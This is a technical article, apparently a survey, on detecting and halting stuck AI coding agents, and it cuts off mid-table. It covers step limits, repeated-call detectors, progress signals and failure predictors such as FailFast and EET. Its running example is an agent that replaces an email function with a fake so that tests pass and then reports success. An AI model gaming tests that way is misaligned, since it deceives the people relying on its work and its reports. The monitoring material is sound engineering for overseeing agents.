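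IAL-Scan's perfect score of 68 is also inflated, because the list of confirmed failures came from that same run. When the researchers reviewed the alerts that only Codex or GPT-5.5 had raised, they found seven more real failures. IAL-Scan therefore found at most 91% of the failures (68 of 75), since all three methods may have missed others.

The comparison also placed tight limits on the alternatives. Codex had three minutes per project and hit the time limit or an error in 75 of the 264. GPT-5.5 received at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, so it read only about a quarter of the files in full. Both might have found more with more time and money. Still, Codex used over thirty times as many tokens as IAL-Scan and found fewer of the failures, so a dedicated analysis looks worthwhile for anyone checking many projects.

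IAL-Scan can't detect a purely semantic lack of progress, which Hou and colleagues exclude from their definition. For example, the password-reset agent alternates between satisfying two contradictory tests. If its loop has a cap of 200 turns, the loop passes the bound-coverage check, although the agent may waste nearly all of those turns.

### Is a step limit only a fuse?

Because of that waste, people often object that step limits are only fuses, which prevent the worst outcome but act late. If an agent gets stuck at turn 20 and runs until it hits a cap of 200, more than 98% of the tokens it reads come after it got stuck, assuming its context grows as in the earlier cost example.

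Teams may also raise the limit as soon as one hard task hits it. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, hitting the limit is often due to an infinite loop, but complex graphs may reach the default naturally, and the page includes code that raises the limit to 1,000. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, a forum user ran into the limit of 25, and the first reply gave code for raising it to 50. Raising the limit is easy, though these examples don't show how often teams do it.

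The krishnaik.in lesson is right that raising the limit doesn't fix a stuck agent, because a loop that can't make progress will reach any limit. But its claim that raising the limit is almost never the fix is too strong as a general rule. Many coding tasks need far more than the 12 or so model calls that LangGraph's default limit of 25 allows, so a team may have good reason to raise it.

Raising a well-chosen limit for every task is harder to justify. Suppose that out of a hundred tasks, ten get stuck and one needs 150 turns. With the same growing context, the ten stuck runs read 34.5 million tokens under a cap of 50 turns and 438 million under a cap of 200. The team would pay for about 400 million extra tokens to finish one task, so it would do better to raise the cap for that task alone. A team can choose its usual cap by measuring when extra turns stop producing solutions. In the CodeTracer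 study, Claude Sonnet 4 reached that point at about 100 iterations.

The main argument for a step limit is that it requires no judgement about progress. A breaker that checks for progress has to infer it from the agent's actions, so it may not trip if the agent keeps editing files or makes one test pass while breaking another. A step limit applies at the same count whether the agent is stuck, drifting or still checking a finished patch. If the counter covers the loop that repeats, the maximum number of steps is known before the run starts.

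A team can also use two limits, one as a working budget and a much higher one as a backstop. In the forum thread, pawel-twardziak suggests stopping an agent after 15 model calls or 60 tool calls and setting the recursion limit to 200. The call limits are based on what the product needs, and they end the run normally, so the caller gets the partial work back. The recursion limit is meant only to catch bugs, so it is set at five to ten times the most super-steps a normal run could need. If a hard task needs more calls, the team can raise the call limits for that task without changing the recursion limit.

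## Detecting repetition and lack of progress

A breaker needs a signal that distinguishes a stuck run from one that is merely long, so that it can halt the stuck run before the step limit. The harness can compute several such signals because it executes every tool call and receives every result.

### Fingerprinting tool calls

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a detector for repeated tool calls in OpenDev, an open-source terminal coding agent. Bui added it after seeing agents repeatedly make the same call, for example to read a file that didn't exist. OpenDev already capped iterations and counted consecutive reads, but these safeguards acted late and didn't distinguish identical calls from different calls to the same tool.

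For each call, OpenDev computes an MD5 hash of the tool's name and arguments. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same input and almost certainly different for any other, so it can serve as a fingerprint. OpenDev keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints and acts when one of them occurs three times. Simplified, the procedure is:

```
for each call the model requests:
    fp = md5(tool name, arguments)
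    add fp to the last 20 fingerprints
    if fp occurs fewer than 3 times:
        run the call
    else if the model has had no warning about fp:
        skip the call and warn the model
    else:
        pause and ask the user: Allow or Break?
```

The warning identifies the repeated call and includes an instruction to try a different approach. If the model makes the call again, OpenDev pauses and offers two options. Allow lets the call run once and then re-arms the detector, while Break adds a guidance message and resets the loop. Bui argues for this second tier because a pause stops the model even if it ignores the warning.

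Suppose the password-reset agent, which still has no mail server, makes these ten calls:

| Call | Request | Copies so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run email test | 1 | connection refused |
| 2 | read mailer.ts | 1 | runs |
| 3 | run email test | 2 | connection refused |
| 4 | raise timeout to 30 seconds | 1 | runs |
| 5 | run email test | 3 | skipped, with a warning |
| 6 | read config.ts | 1 | runs |
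| 7 | raise timeout to 60 seconds | 1 | runs |
| 8 | run email test | 4 | pause; the user picks Allow; connection refused |
| 9 | read mailer.ts | 2 | runs |
| 10 | run email test | 5 | the detector trips again |

The two timeout edits have different fingerprints because their arguments differ, but the test command never changes, so the detector triggers at the third attempt.

Bui's printed algorithm differs from this description by pausing without a warning and by checking whether any fingerprint in the window, not just the newest, occurs three times. Taken literally, it would also have paused calls 6, 7 and 9, because three copies of the email test were still in the window. Counting only the new call's fingerprint or clearing the window after each trip would prevent these extra pauses.

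The number of repeats and the size of the window determine which loops the rule can catch. Suppose a loop consists of m different calls, each made once per round. The k-th copy of the first call comes at call (k − 1)m + 1, and all k copies fit in a window of w calls only if

(k − 1)m + 1 ≤ w

With OpenDev's k = 3 and w = 20, m can be at most 9, so an agent cycling through ten different calls would never trip the detector. A rule that trips on a single repeat (k = 2) would catch loops of up to 19 calls, and catch them sooner. But it would have tripped at call 3 in the table, and would also trip on most healthy coding runs. In Anthropic's auth.ts example, the agent ran the same tests before and after its edit, as it should have.

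Even a threshold of three repeats may be too low. An agent that fixes failing tests one at a time runs the same test command after every edit. Its third run trips the detector even if fewer tests fail each time, because the fingerprint covers the request but not the result. OpenDev also shortens tool results to save context, so an agent may have good reason to read the same file again. These false trips do little harm at first, because the warning skips only one call. But an agent that needs the test result will probably ask for it again, and an unattended run then waits until someone returns to pick Allow.

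### Comparing results as well as calls

OpenHands, the framework from the termination-lag study, compares results too. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* lists five patterns, and the detector is on by default.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages with no user input or meaningful progress between them | 3 messages |
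| Two pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window overflows repeatedly | not specified |

An older version of the OpenHands code requires the matching actions to be the most recent ones, with nothing in between. This avoids false trips on an agent that alternates between useful edits and test runs, because each edit is different. But it misses the email-test loop, in which the agent always reads or edits something between attempts.

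The older code checks only the last six steps for alternation, which is three rounds of two steps. If the agent caught between two contradictory tests runs the tests after every edit, its loop has four steps: edit, test, reverse the edit, test. The pattern for two alternating steps never matches this loop. OpenDev's looser rule would catch it at the third test run.

The detector also needs a definition of "the same action". According to its documentation, OpenHands compares actions by tool name, content and the model's thought (the reasoning that accompanies the call). Two identical test commands may therefore count as different actions if the model introduces one with "Let me check again" and the other with "Let me retry".

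According to the documentation, results are compared by tool name and full content. In the older code, OpenHands compared shell results only by the command and its exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Four checks of a build that printed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would therefore have matched. Comparing the full content avoids this but can miss real repetition, because a test runner that prints how long it took produces slightly different text every time.

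The older code also appears to have a bug. One check is meant to catch a harness that keeps shortening the history with no other event in between. It waits until there have been ten shortenings, but then trips if any two consecutive ones among the last ten have no other event between them. A long, healthy session could therefore trip it if it shortens its history twice in a row.

### From repeated calls to missing progress

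An agent can get stuck without repeating a call, so some breakers look for progress instead. A progress signal is an observable sign that the work advances, such as a changed file, a commit or a newly passing test. Ralph for Claude Code, an open-source version of Huntley's loop, checks for such signals after each Claude Code session. By default its breaker opens after any of these:

- three sessions in a row with no file changes
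- five sessions with the same error
- a fall of more than 70% in the length of the output

(After a cooldown, it lets a trial session through.)

These rules act more slowly than a detector inside the session. A session can last up to 15 minutes by default, so three without a file change can take 45 minutes and five with the same error can take 75. The rule about output is probably the least reliable of the three. Output may well shrink when an agent is stuck, but it also shrinks when an agent builds a feature in one session and corrects a typo in the next. The documentation gives no baseline for the 70% figure.

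To count errors, the program has to find them in Claude Code's JSON output. A field such as `is_error` contains the word "error" even when its value is false, so a plain search for the word would find an error in every successful session. The program uses a two-stage filter that first discards such field names and then looks for real error messages in what remains. It also matches errors that span several lines, so that it can detect when the same problem has come back.

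A similar mistake affected the check for Anthropic's five-hour usage limit. According to Ralph for Claude Code's *CLAUDE.md*, the output includes text from files the agent has read. If one of those files mentioned a "5-hour limit", a simple text search could falsely indicate that the account had reached its limit. The program now looks first for a structured message from Claude Code reporting that the service rejected a request. As a fallback, it searches only the last 30 lines of text, excluding tool results.

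### Commits that didn't count as progress

The changelog of Ralph for Claude Code also records false trips in the progress check. Version 0.11.4 fixed a fault in which Git commits made during a session didn't count as progress. In *fix(analyzer): detect progress from committed work and embedded RALPH_STATUS*, a fix proposed in February, enlego (2026) traces the same fault in the code that analyses JSON output. That code used `git diff`, which lists only changes that the agent hasn't committed yet. If an agent committed its work at the end of every session, `git diff` listed nothing, and the breaker opened after three productive sessions. Committing after each task is a good habit, and Huntley's method relies on it, so the fault affected the agents that followed the instructions most closely.

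enlego proposed also looking for a commit made in the last 20 minutes. The project's maintainer, frankbria, agreed that the problem was real but objected to the fixed window. If a session takes longer than 20 minutes, the check can miss a commit from its beginning. If sessions are short, it can credit one session with another's commit. With five-minute sessions, for instance, a single commit at the end of one session could make the next three look productive too. frankbria suggested counting only commits made after the session's recorded start time.

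Ralph for Claude Code uses a more exact comparison when a session times out. It records the current commit at the start of each session and, after a timeout, compares the code with that commit, including uncommitted changes. If files have changed, it treats the session as productive and analyses it normally; otherwise it records an error. Without this comparison, useful sessions that exceed the 15-minute limit would look like failures.

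enlego also wanted the program to count tasks that the agent reported as completed. This would help when Git shows no change, but it weakens the breaker, because the model would then supply part of the evidence that its own run is going well. The password-reset agent that replaced its email function with a fake would report a completed task in all sincerity.

### Making the same error match

Error messages often contain details that change between attempts, such as line numbers or memory addresses. If the breaker compares the raw text, an old error looks new when its line number changes. ralph-starter, another tool for running Ralph loops, normalises messages before comparing them, according to its *Circuit Breaker* documentation. It replaces numbers with N, hexadecimal values such as 0x7f3a with HEX and code locations with STACK. It then converts the text to lower case, trims it and keeps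 at most 500 characters.

Here is what this does to two errors from the email test, with the placeholders left in capitals:

```
attempt 1    Error: connection refused, port 25 at sendMail (/src/mailer.ts:42:15)
attempt 2    Error: connection refused, port 25 at sendMail (/src/mailer.ts:58:15)
both become  error: connection refused, port N STACK
```

The tool then hashes the result and uses the first eight characters of the hash to identify the error. It counts the second error as a repeat of the first, even though the agent's edits have moved the call from line 42 to line 58.

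The order of the replacements matters. The documentation lists numbers before hexadecimal values. If the code replaced them in that order, 0x7f3a would become NxNfNa before the tool looked for hexadecimal values, and the same error at another address could still look new.

Normalising can also make different errors look the same. "12 tests failed" and "3 tests failed" both become "N tests failed", which hides the progress of an agent that has fixed nine tests. Similarly, a missing page (HTTP status 404) becomes indistinguishable from a server error (500). Cutting messages to 500 characters can have the same effect if each begins with a long standard header. A more careful version would keep test counts and status codes, and replace only recognisable line numbers, times and addresses.

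ralph-starter trips after three failed iterations in a row, or after the same error has occurred five times in total. A success resets the first count but not the second. An agent that fails twice, succeeds once and then fails twice more has only two failures in a row, but if all four had the same cause, one more trips the breaker. This catches an agent that keeps coming back to an old problem between successes. In a very long run, though, it could also trip on a minor error that the agent resolves each time.

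The thresholds vary with the task. For test-driven development, in which the agent writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, ralph-starter allows five failures in a row but only three occurrences of the same error. For database migrations, its breaker trips on the first failure.

### Four hard cases

The signals fail in different situations:

| Signal | Polling | Long reading | Reworded attempts | Useless edits |
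|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in 20 | False trip | Stays closed unless the agent rereads files | Misses them | Trips if the same test follows each edit, but also on useful edits |
| Same call and result four times in a row | False trip if the answer stays the same | Stays closed | Misses them | Misses them |
| No changed files for three sessions | False trip if it lasts that long | False trip if it lasts that long | Misses them if files change | Misses them |
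| Same error several times | Stays closed | Stays closed | Trips if the error text matches | Trips if the error stays the same |

Polling means checking repeatedly whether something has finished. Suppose the password-reset agent has submitted its branch to a test server, which needs ten minutes, and checks the status once a minute. OpenDev would stop the third check. The user might then have to approve each later check, because Allow covers only one call. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* has a separate detector for polling that returns the same result each time, but "still running" is a normal result during those ten minutes. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* exempts calls to its built-in task tools. A cleaner solution is to have the harness do the waiting, through a single tool call that returns when the tests finish or a timeout expires. The model then doesn't need to poll, and the wait requires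 no extra model calls.

Reading without editing is harder to judge. An agent new to a large codebase may read dozens of files before its first edit, and if it reads each one once, it won't trip the call detectors. A rule based on changed files can't distinguish this from being stuck. Three sessions should be enough to produce an edit in most tasks, but a task to investigate a bug and report the cause may never need one. A team could ask the agent to write its findings to a file, which would count as a change, but a stuck agent could then keep the breaker closed by adding to its notes. Heavy reading can also be a sign of trouble, as it was in Li and colleagues' failed runs.

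Reworded attempts defeat exact fingerprints. The agent might run the email test by its name, then by its file, then as part of the full suite:

```
npm test -- email
npx jest email.test.ts
npm test
```

All three can fail because the mail server is missing, but each has a different fingerprint. OpenRouter's detector can recognise a repeated call when the model has rearranged its JSON fields, but OpenRouter says it doesn't catch loops with changing inputs. The detector in *Module loop_detector* addresses this by treating five or more calls to the same tool as a lack of progress if the arguments differ but the result is identical each time. This would catch the rewordings, as long as the output contains no times or other details that vary.

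The same rule can trip the breaker during a sensible search. To find out how the application sends email, the agent might search the code for "sendMail", "mailer", "smtp", "nodemailer" and "notify", and get "no matches" five times. Together, these results suggest that the application can't send email yet, which is useful to know before the agent starts work.

The main weakness of file-based progress signals is that they count any edit as progress, even a useless one such as raising the timeout for a server that doesn't exist. Passing tests are better evidence, but an agent with two contradictory tests can alternate between them, making one newly pass on every turn while the other fails. A stricter rule would count progress only when the total number of passing tests exceeds its previous best. The breaker would then trip in this loop, because the total never rises. The rule needs tests that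 the agent can't edit, and it doesn't suit tasks such as refactoring, where every test passes from the start.

A breaker could also hash the project's files after each edit and compare the result with earlier hashes. A match means the agent has undone its own work. One match is normal, since agents try ideas and abandon them, but returning to the same state three or four times is strong evidence of a loop. This check would miss a loop in which the agent left a different comment in the code each time, because the hashes would differ.

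None of these signals detects a false success. With the fake email function, the files change, the error disappears and more tests pass.

### Thresholds without error rates

All the thresholds in these tools are defaults that their developers chose. OpenHands, Ralph for Claude Code and ralph-starter publish no rates of false trips or missed loops for theirs. Bui explains that OpenDev needed its detector because of loops seen during development, which is good evidence that the loops occur but doesn't settle whether three repeats is the right number. Ralph for Claude Code passes all 784 of its automated tests, but those check whether the program works as its developers intended, not how often three sessions without a file change mean that an agent is stuck.

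The tools also differ in how many repeats of an identical call count as a loop. The threshold is three in OpenDev and four in OpenHands if the result is the same too. According to a comment in code from CleverThis, which also uses four, lower thresholds give more false positives, and higher ones waste more time before the program diagnoses a hang.

Small error rates add up over a run, because a detector checks after every call. If each check has a probability p of a false trip, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false trip in n calls is

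1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that seems reliable on short tasks can become a nuisance on long ones, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task with 200 checks has about an 18% chance of at least one. This is only a rough guide, since real checks aren't independent and the same polling loop can trigger several false alarms in a row.

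A team could measure its own rates by replaying recorded runs through the detector. The false-trip rate is the share of successful runs that the detector would have halted, and the miss rate is the share of failed runs that it would have let continue to the end. The team could then try other thresholds on the same recordings without running the agent again. Li and colleagues' collection has the step-by-step records and known outcomes needed for this, but it lacks the timed-out runs, which probably include many of the loops a detector should catch. Replaying also works better for halts than for warnings, because a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a warning.

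## Predicting failure before the run ends

The detectors described above each look for one pattern, such as three identical calls. A predictor combines many signs from the run so far into an estimate of how likely the run is to succeed, and the breaker trips when that estimate falls too low. To build one, developers usually run an agent to completion on many tasks, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a small model to predict the label from the early part of the run.

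### Counting good and bad halts

A "positive" is a run that the predictor flags as failing and the breaker halts. A true positive would have failed if allowed to continue, and a false positive is a false trip, so the false-positive rate is the same as the false-trip rate. Recall is the share of failing runs that the breaker halts, and precision is the share of halted runs that would have failed.

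Suppose a team makes 100 runs. Sixty succeed and use 1 million tokens each, and 40 fail and use 2 million each, for a total of 140 million. A breaker halts 20 of the failures halfway, which saves 20 million tokens. It also halts three good runs halfway, and the team repeats them successfully. The three abandoned halves cost 1.5 million tokens, so the net saving is

(20 − 1.5) / 140 = 13.2%

This breaker has a recall of 50%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 87%. It would save much less for a team whose agent rarely fails. With 90 successes and 10 failures, a breaker with the same rates would save 5 million tokens on failures and waste 2.25 million on runs that would have succeeded, a net saving of 2.5%. Nearly half of the halts would be false trips.

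In the original example, a cap of 1 million tokens would do better than the predictor. It would stop all 40 failed runs halfway, saving 40 million tokens, without stopping any successful ones. In practice, successful and failed runs overlap in length, so no cap separates them this neatly. But failed runs tend to be longer, so a predictor is worth building only if it beats a simple length limit.

### When stopping pays

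A run should continue only while the expected value of further work exceeds its expected cost. If p is the probability of success, V the value of a solved task and C the expected cost of the remaining work, the run should continue while

pV > C

The rule leaves out tokens already spent, because the team has paid for them either way. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) makes the same point about stopping a model partway through a task. If a solved task is worth $10 and the remaining work is expected to cost $2, the run should continue when its chance of success is above 20%, even if it has already cost $15.

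Stopping may also free the team to do something better. Under the rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model that can give up partway through an answer should do so when its expected reward falls below the value of the fallback. Suppose a success is worth $10. A run with a 30% chance of success and $2 of work left is worth $3 − $2 = $1. If a fresh attempt would cost $3 and succeed half the time, it is worth $5 − $3 = $2, so the team should restart. But if the old run needs only $0.50 more work, it is worth $2.50 and should continue.

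Continuing doesn't commit the team to finishing, and one more step may be worth taking for what it reveals. Suppose a run has a 15% chance of success and $2 of work left. Finishing it is worth $1.50 − $2, which is a loss. But the next step is a test that costs $0.20. It has a 25% chance of passing, which would raise the chance of success to 60%, and if it fails, the run is hopeless. Running the test and stopping if it fails is worth

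−0.20 + 0.25 × (0.60 × 10 − 1.80) = $0.85

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calls this the option value of continuing. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a general version of the rule. If W_d is the value of stopping after step d, c the cost of a step, and F_d the best value still obtainable, then

F_d = max{W_d, F_(d+1) − c}

Stopping is optimal when W_d is at least F_(d+1) − c. The comparison is with the best later outcome, so a step with no visible gain can still be worthwhile.

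In practice, p is hard to estimate, and few teams assign a value to a solved task. Working predictors usually trip at a fixed confidence level instead, or at a threshold chosen to keep the false-positive rate acceptable.

### AgentStop

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor designed to save energy on laptops that run the model locally. For each step, the predictor uses the ten lowest probabilities that the model assigned to its own output tokens, the number of tokens it wrote, and the overlap with the previous step. Low probabilities suggest that the model was unsure, and a high overlap suggests a loop. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the run will succeed. The predictor checks each run once, at a fixed step, and uses almost no energy.

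On SWE-bench Verified, an agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 94 of the 500 tasks, and its failed runs used about twice as much energy as its successful ones. With the check at step 5, AgentStop reduced wasted energy by up to 18–19% and lost less than 5% of the successes. Wasted energy includes energy spent on runs that would have succeeded if the predictor hadn't halted them. Pham and colleagues excluded everything after step 60 because no run succeeded beyond that point. A plain step limit could have saved that energy, so counting it would have inflated AgentStop's saving.

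The predictions were only moderately good. Given one successful run and one failed run, the predictor would pick out the failed one about 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear whether a predictor trained on one agent works on another.

### FailFast

AgentStop needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. FailFast, the monitor described in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, much smaller than the models it monitors. It reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, including the agent's reasoning, commands and results. It also reads the most recent step that produced a patch, even if that step is older than the last eight.

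The researchers collected data by having Qwen3.6-27B attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 11 times each, using mini-SWE-agent. They used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. Because a run's final outcome is weak evidence about any single step, they also replayed the agent's commands and ran the benchmark's tests on its intermediate patches. They trained the monitor to estimate both how many of the originally failing tests now passed and how the run would end. They also trained it on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, to keep it from learning only which tasks are hard.

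At each step, FailFast combines three numbers into a probability of failure:

p_fail = σ(w₁v + w₂g + w₃φ + b)

Here v is the predicted outcome, g is the estimated progress on the tests, and φ is the share of the 100-step limit used so far. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to finished runs, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If p_fail exceeds a threshold, the step counts as a vote to stop. The breaker trips after a set number of votes, in total or in a row. It ignores the first 20 steps because early predictions are noisy.

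Wang and colleagues looked for the combination of threshold and vote count that caught the most failures while halting no more than about 5% of successful runs, their false-positive target. The target applies to the whole run because false alarms add up over repeated checks. They chose these settings using the test runs themselves, which could inflate the results, but they report that a cross-check with separate tasks gave nearly the same performance.

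The test set for Qwen3.6-27B had 500 runs, of which 333 succeeded. With the 5% target, the breaker halted 67 runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. It caught 30.5% of the failures and saved 20.4% of all tokens. That saving includes the unused tokens from the 16 runs that would have succeeded, and it doesn't subtract the tokens needed to repeat them. Without repeats, the agent would have solved 317 tasks instead of 333.

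The next table shows the tokens saved at the 5% target. The last column is for a control that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

| Model doing the work | FailFast | AgentStop, checking every step | Step count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | not applicable | 12.0% |

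The comparison with AgentStop looks fair because Wang and colleagues trained it on the same runs and let it check after every step, which caught considerably more failures than its original single check. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three methods caught about 35% of the failures, but FailFast saved more because it tripped earlier. Counting steps already saved 10–12%, so the monitor itself added about four to nine percentage points. Running it increased computation by less than 1%.

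The monitor was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, so the other three rows show how well it transfers. Its threshold still had to be reset for each model using finished runs from that model. The transferred monitor also saved less than monitors trained on each model's own runs, which saved 27.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and 22.8% on Gemma4-31B at the same target.

### What the restart keeps

A halted run may contain useful work. Wang and colleagues cite a study, *AgentLens*, that classed 54.9% of the failing runs it analysed as structurally close to known good ones. The second half of their system, RestartSmart, therefore gives a new session access to the old run's edits.

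The new session uses the same model with a fresh step limit, but without the old conversation. Wang and colleagues had found that written summaries of the failed attempt tended to make the new session repeat the same faulty reasoning. Instead, the harness saves the old changes as a patch, initially not applied, that the agent can inspect, apply or remove with a command. A note warns the agent that the edits may be wrong and tells it to reproduce the issue before applying them.

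To avoid saving a half-finished edit, the harness also lets the old run continue after the alarm until it makes its next edit, then waits until five steps pass without another. This uses more tokens, but fewer good runs fail as a result. With a 25% false-positive target on Qwen3.6-27B, 8.8% of the falsely halted runs failed after a restart, compared with 18.8% when the harness stopped them at the alarm.

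The researchers compared this with a cold restart, which begins again from nothing:

| Model and false-positive target | Solved without a breaker | Cold restart | Restart with old edits | Extra tokens, cold | Extra tokens, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 52.2% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
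| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |

The extra token count already subtracts the tokens saved by halting runs early. A team can't get both the 14.6–20.4% savings and these gains, because the 5% target halts too few runs for restarts to help much. The advantage over a cold restart is statistically clear for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models combined, but not for either of the other two alone.

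A condition from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, explains why the cold restart achieved so little. Let f be the share of runs that fail without an intervention, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by fr − (1 − f)d, so the intervention helps only if

f > d / (r + d)

With the 25% target on Qwen3.6-27B, cold restarts rescued 23 of the 167 failures and ruined 22 of the 333 successes. At those rates, restarting gives a net gain only if the agent fails more than 32.4% of tasks. It failed 33.4%, so the net gain was one task. Restarts that kept the old edits rescued 33 failures and ruined seven successes, which lowers the required failure rate to about 10%.

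Vasudev and colleagues ran their experiments on question answering and a simulated household, not on coding. Their predictor separated successes from failures well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when it triggered a step that undid the agent's last action, one model's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to 38%. They recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, to measure f, r and d before deploying it.

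### Learning from earlier issues

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), short for experience-driven early termination, uses past tasks to help decide when to stop a run. After the agent solves an issue, a language model condenses the run into a short record with a description of the issue, the main steps, the test result, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 with reasons. EET discards failed attempts because its designers expected little reusable value from them. For a new issue, it finds the stored description with the most similar wording and gives that record to the agent if the match is close enough.

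While the agent works on a patch, it rates its confidence after each code edit and test run, and it stops work on that patch if the rating is above 90. Some agents write several candidate patches and then select one, so EET also has the model rate each finished candidate. The agent stops writing candidates if the rating is above 90, because the patch is probably correct, or below 40, because the issue is probably too hard. Otherwise it writes another, up to its usual maximum. Only the lower threshold predicts failure, while the upper ones are meant to prevent unnecessary work after a correct fix, the problem that Cim and colleagues measured.

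Guo and colleagues built the records from 207 issues in SWE-bench Lite and tested EET on SWE-bench Verified, after removing any overlap:

| Agent and model | Solved without EET | Solved with EET | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | 33.2% | 41.0% | −55.1% |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.6% | 49.8% | −32.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 56.6% | −19.4% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 67.0% | −19.3% |
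| Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 66.2% | −28.2% |
| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 70.0% | −36.7% |

The average saving was 31.8%, and the largest loss was 0.2 percentage points, or one task in 500. The savings don't account for the one-time cost of building the records, which was $3.80 to $31.50. The gains for Agentless probably come from the advice in the records, since stopping early doesn't by itself solve more issues.

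An ablation on Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini tested early stopping and the records separately. Early stopping alone cut costs by 58.9%, but the agent solved 10.4 percentage points fewer tasks. The records alone raised costs by 3.1% and left the share of tasks solved almost unchanged. For this agent, then, the savings came from early stopping, and the records kept the agent from stopping too soon. A blunter method capped turns at the 25th percentile of earlier runs and extended the cap once, to the median. It reduced the share of tasks solved by 10.7 points on average.

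Guo and colleagues report that EET stopped early on 8.6–14.0% of issues, but this rate probably leaves out some of the stops. Trae Agent normally writes three patches per issue, and with EET the average fell to between 2.1 and 2.5. Stopping after one patch on 14% of issues would lower the average only to about 2.7.

The results are also sensitive to the confidence thresholds. On 100 issues set aside for tuning, Mini-SWE-Agent solved 24 with the threshold for finishing a patch at 90, 20 at 85, and 8 at 70. The same model writes the patch and rates it, so a model that replaced the email function with a fake might well rate its work above 90. For the agents that Guo and colleagues checked, patches rated above 90 passed the tests 64–93% of the time, and those rated below 40 passed 9–14% of the time. The ratings are informative, but with the weakest combination of agent and model, more than a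 third of the patches rated above 90 failed.

### Failing runs or hard tasks?

A predictor can look accurate because it recognises hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second 90% scores 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, which is chance, because all ten attempts get the same predicted risk.

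Early predictors scored 0.50–0.55 on comparisons between attempts at the same task. Halting runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84–0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, when stopping would save less.

In *Continue or Restart?*, a study of 147,002 recorded runs, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of FailFast's monitor. After 20,000 tokens, the monitor scored 0.50 within tasks. They also simulated cold restarts under a shared token limit, so an agent that restarted at 20,000 tokens under a 75,000-token limit had 55,000 left. In 216 of 224 combinations of settings, letting the original run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. Restarts guided by a predictor beat random restarts by up to two percentage points, almost entirely because the predictor avoided restarting runs on easy tasks.

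This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' results. Srinivasan and colleagues' version learned only from final outcomes, without the test progress of intermediate patches, and their restarts discarded all edits. FailFast also keeps checking later in the run, when predictions are better. But an ablation suggests it also relies heavily on task difficulty. When Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from its input but kept the issue text, recall at the 5% target fell from 30.5% to 22.8% on Qwen3.6-27B, and only from 39.8% to 39.0% on Qwen3.5-9B. The recent steps mattered more at looser targets.

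If a predictor mostly detects hard tasks, it saves the most money when used before the run starts. A team could then give the password-reset feature to a stronger model or a person without paying for half a failed run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that dividing a fixed token budget among tasks in this way worked better than halting runs partway.

### Predictors outside the benchmark

FailFast learned from benchmark tasks that come with tests for a correct patch. A team's backlog has no such tests for features nobody has built yet. The team could use accepted pull requests as labels instead, but those arrive late and depend on the reviewer. EET has a related cold-start problem because a new project has few solved issues to learn from. In a small test with 50 records instead of the full set, EET's cost saving fell from 18% to 8%.

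Predictors may also become less accurate as models change. A new model may write longer reasoning, take fewer steps or recover from errors that used to be fatal, so a threshold set on the old model's runs could cause many more false trips. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found clearer warning signs in weaker agents, so prediction may get harder as agents improve. Better agents also fail less often, so stopping failing runs early would save less.

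A team may not notice the decline, because it can't see how a halted run would have ended. To check, it can let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue to their normal limit. If 20 of 40 such runs succeed, about half of the breaker's halts are false trips, and the team should raise the threshold or retrain the predictor. The check gives up a tenth of the savings, but the continued runs also provide fresh training data from the current model.

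## Who enforces the stop

A detector or predictor only produces a signal, and the run ends only if something acts on it. The enforcer could be the model, the harness, a separate program or an outside provider.

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
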